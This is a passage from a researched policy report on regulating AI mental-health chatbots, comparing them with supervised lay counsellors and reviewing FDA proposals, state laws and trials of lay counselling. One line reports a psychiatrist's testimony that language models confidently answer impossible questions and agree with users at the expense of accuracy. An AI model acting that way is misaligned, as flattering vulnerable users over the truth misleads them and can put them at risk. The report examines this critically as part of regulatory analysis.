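Shamiri's procedure has three tiers. The lay provider recognises distress and starts a referral, the supervisor manages the case, and psychiatrists or psychologists handle emergencies. Other programmes have similar plans. The Zurich helpers had a written plan for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral steps, and practised it regularly.

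Even so, no more than seven of the 13 asked the actor about risk or protective factors, and only one suggested a safety plan. The results in Nepal, Peru and Uganda were weaker still. Before the EQUIP course, 94% of trainees did something harmful on the item about self-harm. Afterwards the figure fell to 30%, but only 6% had reached a competent level. Hemmo and colleagues suggest that one reason is that helpers rarely have this conversation, because programmes usually screen out people at high risk of suicide.

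This is the weakest part of the case for copying lay counselling. The protection seems to come mostly from keeping high-risk people out of the programme and escalating the cases of any who get in, but escalation fails if the helper never asks the question that would trigger it. Anyone can open a general chatbot, so it would lose the screening and depend much more on asking that question.

Counsellors also refer patients who don't get better. In Goa, according to *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*, a counsellor could add up to two sessions before referring someone who was improving too little. But referral requires a specialist within reach, and Kenya has about two specialists per 100,000 people, with most of the specialists in cities.

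### The specialists behind the counsellors

Task-sharing moves the credential requirement from the counsellors to the specialists who oversee them. These specialists design the treatment, train, test and supervise the counsellors, and take on the patients the counsellors can't help.

The Goa programme had six experts: two psychiatrists, two clinical psychologists and two senior therapists from an earlier trial. By the end of the internship there were 12 counsellors, two for each expert. International specialists trained the experts in the two treatments, checked that they could deliver both competently, and then supervised them every month, in person or by Skype.

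Shamiri spreads its specialists more thinly. Its supervisors have at least a bachelor's degree in clinical or counselling psychology and are registered with Kenya's national board. They train for about three months, partly in scoring sessions consistently, while the people they supervise train for two days. In the Goa scale-up that *Scaling up the task-sharing of psychological therapies* describes, the clinical experts needed both a postgraduate qualification and a minimum score on a scale of supervision quality, so the programme did not assume that a qualified clinician would supervise well.

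A supporter of licensing could fairly reply that all this makes them half right. Peer supervision is the main reason to think credentials could play an even smaller role. After the internship, Goa's counsellors took turns leading the weekly groups, and over three successive periods the average scores they gave recorded sessions moved closer to the experts' averages. But similar averages can hide disagreement about particular sessions, and experts still chose the recordings and scored them separately.

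A bigger worry is that few programmes may run as well as these. Abujaber, Vallières and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the evidence for best practice guidelines in supportive supervision*, reviewed the supervision of lay health workers of all kinds in humanitarian emergencies. They found overloaded and poorly trained supervisors, and cited a study from Ghana in which fewer than 15% of lay workers felt they could rely on their supervisors for support. A law that required "supervision" of an AI service without specifying how many cases, how often and by whom could lead to equally poor supervision.

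### Who has proposed treating AI this way

Few people have proposed treating an AI system as a lay counsellor. The closest proposals are about medicine in general and compare AI to a junior or supervised clinician.

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) contains the most developed proposal, which is to license AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the scheme. An AI system would have to pass "AI national board examinations" and then a supervised pilot, or "residency", in accredited health systems. Its licence would define which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It would take updated tests every year, and a digital board could put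 it on probation, require changes or withdraw the licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as the system gained autonomy.

Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the idea, according to Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*. They think it matters most for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without human supervision.

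The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's template for legislators, also cites nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose professions advanced through "supervised practice and continuous improvement". But to guard against "professional turf wars", it would require a supermajority for any rule restricting what AI may do. This would make it hard to tighten the rules after something went wrong, whereas a lay counsellor's supervisor can take her off a case without a vote.

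Medical residents are training to practise independently, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants have their own degrees and licences. Lay counsellors in task-sharing programmes, by contrast, are supervised for as long as they practise. If regulators think of an AI as a lay counsellor rather than a trainee, they will ask who pays for permanent supervision instead of when supervision can end.

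In mental health, most proposals have AI work alongside a human helper. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* explicitly compares AI with task-sharing, but it does so for software that suggests corrections to peer counsellors. Grand Challenges Canada, which funds global health projects, has published a field guide on using AI to support task-sharing programmes. *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design* recommends that health professionals remain the main decision-makers wherever chatbots do clinical work.

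Counsellors at a crisis line in India already check suggestions from an AI "copilot" as they talk to clients over WhatsApp. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (2026) analysed 27,778 messages that 108 of these counsellors had edited. The counsellors reported less mental strain and greater efficiency, but they also worried about losing their skills and relying on the tool too much. Depending on the AI's suggestions makes counsellors worse at checking them.

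According to *Governing AI in Mental Health*, lawmakers in Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Texas have proposed that professionals supervise mental health AI in real time, or that someone monitor it continuously. Lay counsellors get far less oversight. Even in Goa, where they were supervised closely, experts listened to a recording of roughly one session per counsellor per month.

The argument for treating a therapy app as a lay counsellor therefore has to come from the programmes. They relied on watching helpers handle a difficult role play, listening to them deliver the treatment and having somewhere to send patients the helpers couldn't treat. None relied on a health credential, and the Goa programme excluded people who had one. An actor could already type the Zurich script to a chatbot. But when supervisors test a person, they assume that fifteen good minutes help predict how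 she will do in next week's session, and that she will remember a correction. How much of this kind of supervision carries over to AI depends on whether those assumptions hold for a chatbot.

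## The case for judging the product by its results

Regulators decide whether to approve an antidepressant based on trials that show whether patients improved and what side effects they had, not on its inventor's credentials. Some people would judge AI mental health support the same way. They see a licence or a supervisor as only an indirect sign that patients will do well, and think that with software a regulator can check this more directly.

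Software is also easier to test than people are. Before any patient uses an app, testers can send it a suicidal message in a thousand different wordings, which no examiner could do with a trainee therapist. The results apply to every copy of the app until the developer changes something.

### How an app becomes a medical device

The U.S. FDA already has a system for judging health products. Whether it covers a piece of software depends on the software's intended use, which is mostly what the maker says the product is for. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) uses the term "digital mental health medical devices" for products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition.

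A device's risk class, from Class I (low) to Class III (high), largely determines what evidence the maker needs before selling it. For many moderate-risk devices, the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device can instead go through a route called De Novo, in which the FDA sets conditions that later products of the same kind must also meet. For non-AI therapy software that supplements ordinary care, those conditions include hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

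After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. These reports can reveal rare harms that trials are too small to detect. Suppose an app drives one user in 10,000 to attempt suicide. In a trial of 300 users, there would be a 97% chance of no such attempt, but among a million users there would be about 100. Those attempts would be reported only if somebody connected them with the app. The company may be unable to tell a user who stopped opening the app because she is in hospital from one who stopped because she recovered.

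### The wellness gap

The FDA doesn't enforce device rules against many low-risk products that promise only general wellness. A company that says its app treats depression needs evidence, but one that offers much the same conversation as help with stress may not.

At the FDA advisers' meeting in November 2025, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI described Ash, the company's app for stress and relationship problems, as a low-risk wellness product that existing guidance covers adequately. But Diana Zuckerman, head of the health research group NCHR, argued that wellness products and medical devices overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. She seems right about the risk, which depends more on the user's state than on how the app is advertised. However, a rule that treated every stress app as a medical device would also cover many harmless ones.

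The gap gives companies an incentive to claim less for their products. Device law, like the Illinois act, burdens purpose-built therapy apps the most. General chatbots may not be covered by device law at all, and the committee's chair excluded them from the discussion.

### What the FDA's advisers said

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription app, built on a large language model, that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The patient in the example had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software.

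The advisers thought such an app could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing it, since drug use or a metabolic illness can look like depression. They also wanted the clinician to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They doubted that trials should use waiting lists for comparison. People on a waiting list get no treatment, so such a trial can show that an app is better than nothing but not that it is as good as the care it might replace. The advisers wanted trials to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms, and to count the dangerous situations the app missed.

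The FDA then changed the example. If people who already had a diagnosis could buy the app without a prescription, the committee would consider it only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as it would require for supervised use. An app that diagnosed depression by itself seemed much riskier to the advisers, because it would have to rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts, which they believed the AI systems of 2025 could not do reliably. They considered an app that diagnosed and treated several conditions riskier still. For children and adolescents, they wanted separate large trials and continuous oversight by a clinician.

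The conversation software could have been nearly identical in several of these versions, but the advisers' judgement changed with who could get it and whether a clinician was involved. So even a committee on medical devices considered more than the product itself.

Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that once the FDA has authorised an app that works without a clinician, its maker may cite the authorisation in its defence when an injured user sues. Product approval could make the app safer on average while leaving the people it harms worse off in court.

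### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The law firm Covington & Burling thinks formal policy could be months or years away, and notes that the paper doesn't settle which software counts as a device (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)), so the wellness gap remains.

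The FDA proposes to assess risk by how much the software directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer would not make it count as less directive. Software that patients use directly may rank as riskier because they can't easily check what it tells them.

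The FDA is considering an approach to evidence before sale that is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and ..." (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Developers would begin with laboratory tests of the finished product, since testing the underlying model alone could miss faults in what the user gets. The FDA lists ten abilities to choose from. One is recognising an emergency and escalating, which testers would measure partly by how long the software takes to act as a conversation gets worse. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure. Another ability is staying within its intended role when a user tries to manipulate it.

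Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, testing riskier products more rigorously. They might run the software on old cases, or have it answer live cases while clinicians treat the patients without using its answers. They might also test it with trained actors, much as the psychologists in Zurich did with lay helpers. Only some products would need a trial with real patients.

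Judging a product by its results requires deciding how good those results must be. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA may compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". For a depressed person with no therapist, the more relevant comparison may be with no care at all, but a regulator who adopted that standard would have to approve some rather poor apps and ignore the people who would leave a good therapist to use one.

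The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, has lobbied for this since 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software, frozen months before launch, whereas monitoring can follow the product as it changes. Monitoring is necessary to keep up with software that changes so often and to detect rare harms. But accepting more uncertainty before sale moves some of the risk from the company to its first users, and Zuckerman doubts that an understaffed agency could do the monitoring well.

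The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a narrow tool that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, but Innolitics says a fixed protocol runs behind the conversation. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that there was still no device on the market that used generative AI "in a regulated way".

In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also looks first at what the maker intends the product to do, and then at how much the software does. A company can therefore affect its obligations in Britain too by what it claims.

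### Utah's safety policy defence

Utah tries to deal with the gap by considering how users would see the product. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a licensed therapist, if the supplier says it can help treat a mental health condition or "a reasonable person would believe" it can. A supplier therefore can't avoid the law merely by not using the word "therapy". Scripted meditations and tools that only match people with human therapists are exempt.

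Utah permits mental health chatbots. The chatbots must disclose that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Suppliers may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements for other products. The state can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation, a quarter of the Illinois maximum, but a court can also order them to pay injured consumers the money they earned unlawfully.

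The most unusual part is a legal defence for companies accused of practising without a licence or of unprofessional conduct. To use it, a company must have filed a written safety policy with the state, followed that policy and documented how it built the chatbot. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the company responds to an acute risk of harm. It must also describe how the company tests the chatbot, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist.

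This resembles the standard in a noninferiority trial, but the act sets no margin and includes no method for measuring the risk. It also doesn't require state officials to approve the policy or see the test results before the chatbot goes on sale. A company with careful procedures and a mediocre product might therefore qualify for the defence. Because filing is voluntary, a company can also choose not to file and face any lawsuit without the defence. Utah still asks for more evidence about the product than Illinois does, and it gives companies a reason to write down promises that a court can later enforce.

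### Companion chatbots and crisis lines

New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance and which device regulation mostly doesn't cover. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. California also lets injured users sue and, from July 2027, requires operators to report each year how many referrals they made.

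These laws deal with the danger that worries people most, whatever a company claims its product is. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of results. If a chatbot posted a hotline number in every sad conversation, the count would be high, and nobody would know how many people called or how many suicidal users the chatbot had missed.

### Licensing the AI itself

A different proposal, from Bressman and colleagues, would license the software itself, with board examinations and a "residency". They argue that device regulation is failing because it suits a tool that one manufacturer makes for one narrow task. Penn LDI explains that one company may build a language model, another may adapt it and a third may add features, with no clear line of responsibility.

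A federal board would oversee the scheme so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and the FDA would keep its role before sale. Hospitals could switch off a system if its results fell below their thresholds, and a public database would list models that had been disciplined. At the November 2025 meeting, Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested something similar for therapy chatbots. Assessors would examine the development team and read transcripts or simulated sessions, and checks would continue after release.

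Some model bills for state legislatures also regulate systems by the tasks they perform rather than by the type of product. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would cover any system "reasonably used" for patient-specific tasks that would require a licence if a person did them. That could include a general chatbot that people use for therapy, which a test based on the maker's claims would miss.

The American Medical Association opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). Doctors have an interest in that position, as therapists do in SB 903. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) are more sympathetic to the proposal in their editorial, but they say it would be hard to decide who is responsible for a licensed system and to find regulators who understand it.

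The main objection is that licensing exams rely on assumptions about people that don't hold for language models. An exam for people can be short because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can explain how to assess suicide risk can almost certainly also remember what a client said ten minutes ago and notice when a question makes no sense, so examiners don't test for these abilities. They can't take them for granted in a language model. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA's advisers that models had outscored physicians on licensing exams yet confidently answered impossible questions. They also tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which is a serious fault in a therapist. Bisson et al. (2026) make the general point in *Ethical Governance of Medical AI Agents* that "performance must not be mistaken for competence".

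Newer models may do better on Becker's impossible questions, but that would not justify the assumption behind the exam. The best reply is to test each ability separately, including those that examiners assume people have. The FDA's list partly does this by including whether the software can detect its own uncertainty and whether it answers consistently when a question is reworded. But testers can only look for failures they have thought of. Published test questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score could reflect memorization.

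### Conditions of use

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians. In *Overseeing Agentic AI in Medicine From First Principles* (JAMA Health Forum, September 2026), he calls an AI agent "a technology product sold for profit" and notes that it can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). He wants independent checks on companies' claims about these products and close attention to the conditions in which people use them.

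Nonalgorithmic argues that an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it, and riskier when anyone can get it without a doctor. Similarly, a counselling agent might help someone who uses it in moderation and harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. The paper concludes that a clinician can tell these two users apart and software cannot. That seems wrong if the difference is hours of use, which software can easily count. It is more plausible if the difference is whether long conversations are harming a lonely person or are all that keeps them going.

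Sharfstein would have clinicians and developers decide together which patients an agent serves, how it works with human clinicians and what limits to put on access. A regulator following this approach would approve an app only for the conditions of use under which it had been tested. The regulator might approve a six-week course that a doctor prescribes to adults she has examined, but reject the same software as a free download. These conditions would serve many of the same purposes as a lay counsellor's protocol.

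## Does treatment by trained non-professionals work, and was harm measured?

The argument for supervising AI the way programmes supervise lay counsellors depends on lay counselling being both effective and safe. Researchers have tested its effectiveness in randomized trials with thousands of patients, but they have paid much less attention to its safety.

In most of these trials, the comparison group received "enhanced usual care", meaning the local clinic's normal care plus something extra, such as telling the doctor that the patient had screened positive for depression. Where clinics normally offer very little for depression, this care is easy to improve on.

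### The Friendship Bench trial in Harare

In *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms*, Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues (2016) tested the Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe, which then had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people. They chose 24 of Harare's 42 public primary care clinics and randomly assigned half to offer the programme and half to offer enhanced usual care. They randomized whole clinics because the programme trains staff clinic by clinic.

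Researchers picked patients at random from the waiting queue and gave them a 14-item Zimbabwean questionnaire on symptoms of depression and anxiety. Anyone who scored 9 or more could be eligible. Of the 2,527 people they assessed, 573 joined the trial. Most were women, the median age was 33, and about two in five had HIV.

The trial excluded people who had suicidal intent, psychosis, dementia or end-stage AIDS, were intoxicated, or were already in psychiatric care. It also excluded women who were pregnant or had given birth in the past three months. Staff sent people excluded for psychiatric reasons to a specialist facility in the city. People with suicidal thoughts could take part if a further assessment found no intent, and 75 did. The trial's table of reasons for exclusion does not list suicidal intent, so it is unclear how many people were excluded for it, though they may be among the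 six listed as "medically unfit".

The health workers were all women, with an average age of 53 and ten years of schooling, and had trained for nine days. They used a script to deliver six sessions of problem-solving therapy on a bench outside the clinic. The first session took about an hour and the others 30 to 45 minutes. The median patient attended five of the six. After four sessions, patients could also join a weekly peer group, where they talked while crocheting bags to sell.

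Specialists supported the health workers. After the third session the health worker repeated the questionnaire, and a psychiatrist assessed anyone whose score had risen by one point or more or who reported suicidal thoughts. Under the trial's protocol, *The Friendship Bench programme* (2015), patients in the treatment group with very high depression scores also went straight to a clinical psychologist. In the comparison clinics a nurse evaluated patients, counselled them briefly, and could prescribe an antidepressant or refer them.

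Both groups started with an average score of about 10.5 out of 14. Six months later, researchers interviewed 91% of the patients again. The average score was then 3.8 in the Friendship Bench group and 8.9 in the comparison group. On a separate questionnaire, 14% of the Friendship Bench group still had symptoms of depression, versus 50% of the comparison group.

The trial can't show how much of this came from the therapy, the peer group or the specialists. Extra medication doesn't seem to explain it, since 34 comparison patients saw a specialist and were prescribed fluoxetine, compared with 15 in the Friendship Bench group. The interviewers were not supposed to know which clinics offered the programme, but they worked in the clinics and could have noticed the bench.

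At six months, six people in the treated group (2.3%) reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 32 (12.3%) in the other group. Munetsi, Simms and colleagues (2018), in *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms*, looked separately at the 75 people who had suicidal thoughts at the start. Relative to usual care, treatment lowered their symptom scores by 5.4 points and everyone else's by 4.9. So the patients who might seem too risky for a lay health worker to treat benefited at least as much as the rest.

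An adverse event is any harm or serious worsening that researchers record during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Chibanda and colleagues don't define adverse events, report a count of them, or say who checked for them. Their only sentence on the subject is "There was no evidence of harm associated with the intervention."

### Goa, rural Pakistan and Nairobi

*The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 495 people with moderately severe or severe depression at ten primary health centres in Goa. All received enhanced usual care, and half also saw a lay counsellor. Three months after enrolment, 64% of the counselled patients no longer had significant depression, against 39% of the others, or about one additional recovery for every four people counselled. The most severely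 depressed patients gained the most, and the benefit lasted to 12 months, according to *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme*.

At three months, scores on the main depression scale varied more among the counselled patients (a standard deviation of 15.7, against 13.3). This is consistent with a treatment that helps some people a lot and others hardly at all, but it doesn't show that the treatment made anyone worse.

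The Thinking Healthy Programme treats depression around childbirth. Community health workers in rural Pakistan trained for three days, then visited women at home and used a simplified cognitive behavioural therapy that addresses unhelpful thoughts, activity and family support. *Effectiveness of community health workers delivering preventive interventions* reports four visits in the last month of pregnancy, three in the month after the birth and one a month after that. The trial, which Rahman and colleagues published in 2008, compared 463 women who received the programme with 440 who had ordinary care. According to *Mother-to-mother therapy in India and Pakistan*, the programme more than halved the rate of depression, and the gains held at 12 months.

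Bryant, Schafer and colleagues (2017) tested Problem Management Plus with 421 distressed women in Nairobi who had experienced gender-based violence (*Effectiveness of a brief behavioural intervention on psychological distress among women*). The researchers offered half the women five weekly 90-minute sessions with a lay community health worker and referred the other half to community nurses. The nurses had more education than the lay workers and experience of counselling HIV patients, but no treatment manual or supervision. Three months after treatment ended, average distress on a scale from 0 to 36 had fallen from 19.4 to 8.7 in the lay-worker group and from 18.5 to 11.0 in the nurse group.

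The women seen by lay workers improved more, but this is weak evidence that the lay workers were better counsellors than the nurses. The lay workers visited women at home, while 38% of the women referred to a nurse never went. The comparison group also improved a lot, which shows why studies need one. Without it, readers would probably have credited the programme with the treated women's entire fall in distress, which was more than ten points.

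### The pooled result and the trials that found little

Individual trials vary so much that it helps to combine them. The best attempt is *Association of Task-Shared Psychological Interventions With Depression Outcomes* (Karyotaki, Araya and colleagues, 2022), which uses the original records of 4,145 patients from 11 trials in low- and middle-income countries. Lay counsellors delivered the treatment in five of the trials, peers in three and other non-specialist health workers in three.

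After treatment, patients were 0.32 standard deviations less depressed than comparison patients (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.38). That is about 2 points on the PHQ-9, the 27-point questionnaire that the Goa programme used to screen patients. Remission rates were 69% with treatment and 54% without, so about one in seven treated patients recovered because of the treatment. The effect is modest but worthwhile, given how cheaply programmes can deliver it. Karyotaki and colleagues also found no sign that patients with suicidal thoughts benefited less.

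The Friendship Bench trial was not one of the 11 trials. Its groups differed by 6.4 points on the PHQ-9, about three times the pooled average, so its result is a poor guide to what the next programme will achieve.

The narrow confidence interval describes the average effect across trials. The prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the effect of a new trial would probably fall, ran from −0.12 to 0.76. A new programme could therefore help a great deal or do slightly worse than usual care.

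Some programmes have shown little benefit. A South African trial for pregnant women had an effect of 0.17, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Programmes in India and Pakistan replaced Thinking Healthy's health workers with peers, women from the same communities, and had disappointing results. The Indian trial, with 280 women, had an effect of 0.12 and a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.36. In Pakistan, Sikander and colleagues (2019) randomized 570 women and found no effect on depressive symptoms or remission, although disability improved, according to *Improving mental ill-health with psycho-social group interventions in South Asia*. A follow-up three years later found no difference in depression.

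It isn't clear why two trials of peer delivery gave weak results for a well-tested programme. The peers used a simplified version of the treatment, and women in the comparison groups also improved a lot, which left less room for a difference. The use of peers can't be the whole explanation. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing depressive symptoms among women*, a 2026 review of 11 trials with 4,809 women, found that peers with digital support achieved remission rates that matched or exceeded those of health workers. Still, the weak results came after the programme's developers changed who delivered it and shortened the content. A company that put the same manual into an app would be changing the programme at least as much.

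### Community health workers and university students

If lay treatment works, it matters which lay people deliver it. *A cluster-randomized trial of interventions for adolescent mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Beji-Chauke, Simms and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Friendship Bench for 16- to 19-year-olds, both delivered by people without a mental health credential. Experienced community health workers delivered it in 13 areas of Harare, while psychology undergraduates on a ten-month placement delivered it in 13 others, often in schools and churches.

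The trial enrolled 528 adolescents in its comparison of outcomes. At follow-up, 36% of those who saw students still scored above the cut-off for a probable disorder, compared with 48% of those who saw health workers. After adjustment, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The confidence interval for the difference in average scores ran from 2.1 points in the students' favour to 0.6 points against them, on the 14-point scale. Cholera and COVID-19 disrupted the trial, and researchers lost touch with about half of the participants, which weakens what would otherwise be fairly good evidence that the students were no worse. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show that either version worked.

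The students' version used $7,799 worth of psychologists' time, while the health workers' version used none. In total, the students' version cost more than twice as much.

Interviews suggested one way the choice of helper could affect safety. Adolescents said they would hide problems with sex, drugs or relationships from the older women, whom they expected to judge them, and a health worker can't refer someone because of a danger she doesn't know about. But the students felt less able to help with bereavement, and one described clients' stories as "so disturbing".

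### How the trials recorded harm

| Trial | What counted as harm, and who looked | What they found | People at risk of suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, Harare | No definition; no account of who looked | No count; one sentence reporting no evidence of harm | Staff excluded people with intent and referred them; people with thoughts alone could join |
| Healthy Activity Program, Goa | Deaths, suicide attempts and unplanned hospital admissions; the research team collected the data and a safety committee oversaw the trial | 9 patients with counselling, 10 without | No rule against enrolling them; doctors had guidance on psychiatric referral |
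| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan (2008) | The two later accounts of the trial cited above do not mention adverse events | No figures in those accounts | Not mentioned in those accounts |
| Problem Management Plus, Nairobi | "Adverse reactions", with no full definition; staff monitored them during screening and treatment | 12 during screening, none during treatment | Staff referred women with imminent plans and did not enrol them |
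| Friendship Bench for adolescents, Harare | No definition in the main article | No count in the main article | Staff excluded and referred those with intent; helpers phoned senior colleagues about later warning signs |

The Goa trial is the only one of the five with both a clear definition of harm and a count for each group. Two counselled patients died, compared with none in the other group. Four counselled patients attempted suicide, compared with three, and three had unplanned hospital admissions, compared with seven. Chance could easily explain each of these differences, but the numbers are also too small to rule out a real one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of suicide attempts runs from 0.3 to 6, so the data are about equally consistent with counselling preventing most attempts and with it increasing them several times over.

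The Nairobi figures are harder to interpret because all 12 adverse events were suicide risks that assessors discovered before the trial began, in women who never received the treatment. The figures show that screening caught some people in danger, but they do not measure what happened to women afterwards. Bryant and colleagues nevertheless describe the programme as "safe insofar as it did not cause adverse outcomes".

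Their other results give reason to doubt that nothing bad happened. Of the women they enrolled, 85 had reported suicidal intention in the previous month, and many had recently been assaulted. At the three-month follow-up, about four women in the treated group and five in the comparison group said they had been in hospital. Some of those stays may have been planned or may have come after treatment ended, and nothing suggests that the programme caused them. But the researchers in Goa would have counted any unplanned admission as a serious adverse event. The difference between the nine events recorded in Goa and none in this trial may partly reflect what the researchers chose to count.

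Trials in this field often record harm poorly. *Efficacy and safety of behavioural activation on depression*, a review of trials in people who also had a chronic physical illness, found that only three of 12 gave any data on adverse events. One of the three, in Peru, gave useful figures. Depression worsened in 2.8% of patients who received behavioural activation and 5.1% of those who had enhanced usual care, and suicidal thoughts increased in 3.7% and 7.4%, respectively. Karyotaki and colleagues had individual records from which they could have counted patients whose depression worsened, but they set out to measure symptom severity, response and remission.

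The strongest evidence on safety is a lower rate of suicidal thoughts or attempts among counselled patients, which researchers measured as a benefit. In Goa, 21% of counselled patients reported either in the previous three months, compared with 35% of the others. Together with the similar finding in Harare, this makes it unlikely that lay counselling commonly makes people more suicidal. It is weaker evidence about attempts, which are much rarer than thoughts and did not fall in Goa.

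### What zero events can rule out

In a small trial in Nairobi, women receiving Problem Management Plus (PM+) reported no adverse events. *Feasibility trial of a scalable psychological intervention for women* interpreted this result as "suggesting that PM+ did not cause harm", but the absence of reported events in a small trial is only weak evidence of safety.

Suppose a treatment harms a proportion *p* of patients. The chance that none of *n* patients is harmed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest harm rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm, which is very close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 600 treated people is harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or three people in 600.

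For the 209 women whom Bryant and colleagues assigned to Problem Management Plus, the limit is 1.4%. That is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the researchers would have known about any harm. They lost touch with 53 of the women before the final assessment, and a woman who had become much worse might well be among them. Counting only the 156 who remained raises the limit to 1.9%.

Even combined, the trials are too small to rule out rare serious harms. The 11 trials in the pooled analysis assigned about 2,100 people to treatment. If researchers had checked carefully for a particular serious harm in every trial and found no cases, its true rate could still be as high as one in 700. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 treated patients with no cases.

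The rule also applies only to harms that would not otherwise occur. Some depressed people attempt suicide whatever treatment they get, so researchers have to compare rates between groups, which takes larger trials. In the Goa trial, which had about 250 patients in each group, 1.2% of the comparison group attempted suicide within three months. A trial would need roughly 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

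The trials give good evidence that supervised non-specialists can reduce depression, on average, where the alternative is little or no treatment. They also give some reassurance about common harms but almost none about rare ones, and that reassurance applies only to people like those who took part. Both Friendship Bench trials and the Nairobi trial sent people with suicidal intent or imminent plans elsewhere before treatment began, so their results can't show what would happen if a lay counsellor or a chatbot tried to treat such people.

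## Do specialists get better or safer results with the same treatment?

Most of the trials in poorer countries compared care from lay counsellors with little or no treatment, so they can't show whether a psychologist using the same manual would have done better. Researchers have argued about this since the 1970s, when they usually called helpers without professional mental health training "paraprofessionals".

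### The dispute over paraprofessionals

In 1979 the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed studies that compared paraprofessionals with professionals, most of whom had graduate training. He concluded that paraprofessionals' patients did at least as well, in both the stronger and the weaker studies. A year later Fisher and Nietzel rejected nearly all of the studies in his review, according to *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*.

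In 1984 Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers went further than Durlak, concluding that paraprofessionals get better results than professionals and that the average paraprofessional's patient ended up better off than 63% of professionals' patients. *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?* argued that this conclusion rested on unsuitable studies and invalid statistics. It found the two groups about equal after removing the problematic studies. Professionals were perhaps slightly better with older patients and in brief treatments, the kind that task-sharing programmes and therapy apps offer.

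By 1994, studies still usually found that paraprofessionals did about as well as professionals, according to *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy*, which also reported good results from self-help materials used alone. But weak studies can find no clear difference either because training adds little or because the studies couldn't detect what it adds. For example, if professionals see harder cases, equal results could hide greater skill. A convincing test would randomly assign patients to professionals or paraprofessionals, give both groups of helpers the same treatment manual, and set in advance how large a difference would matter.

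### The SUMMIT trial

*Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression* (Singla, Silver and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, called SUMMIT. It enrolled 1,230 people who were pregnant or had recently given birth, in and around Toronto, Chicago and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The trial offered all of them six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural activation, from a manual based partly on the one lay counsellors use in Goa.

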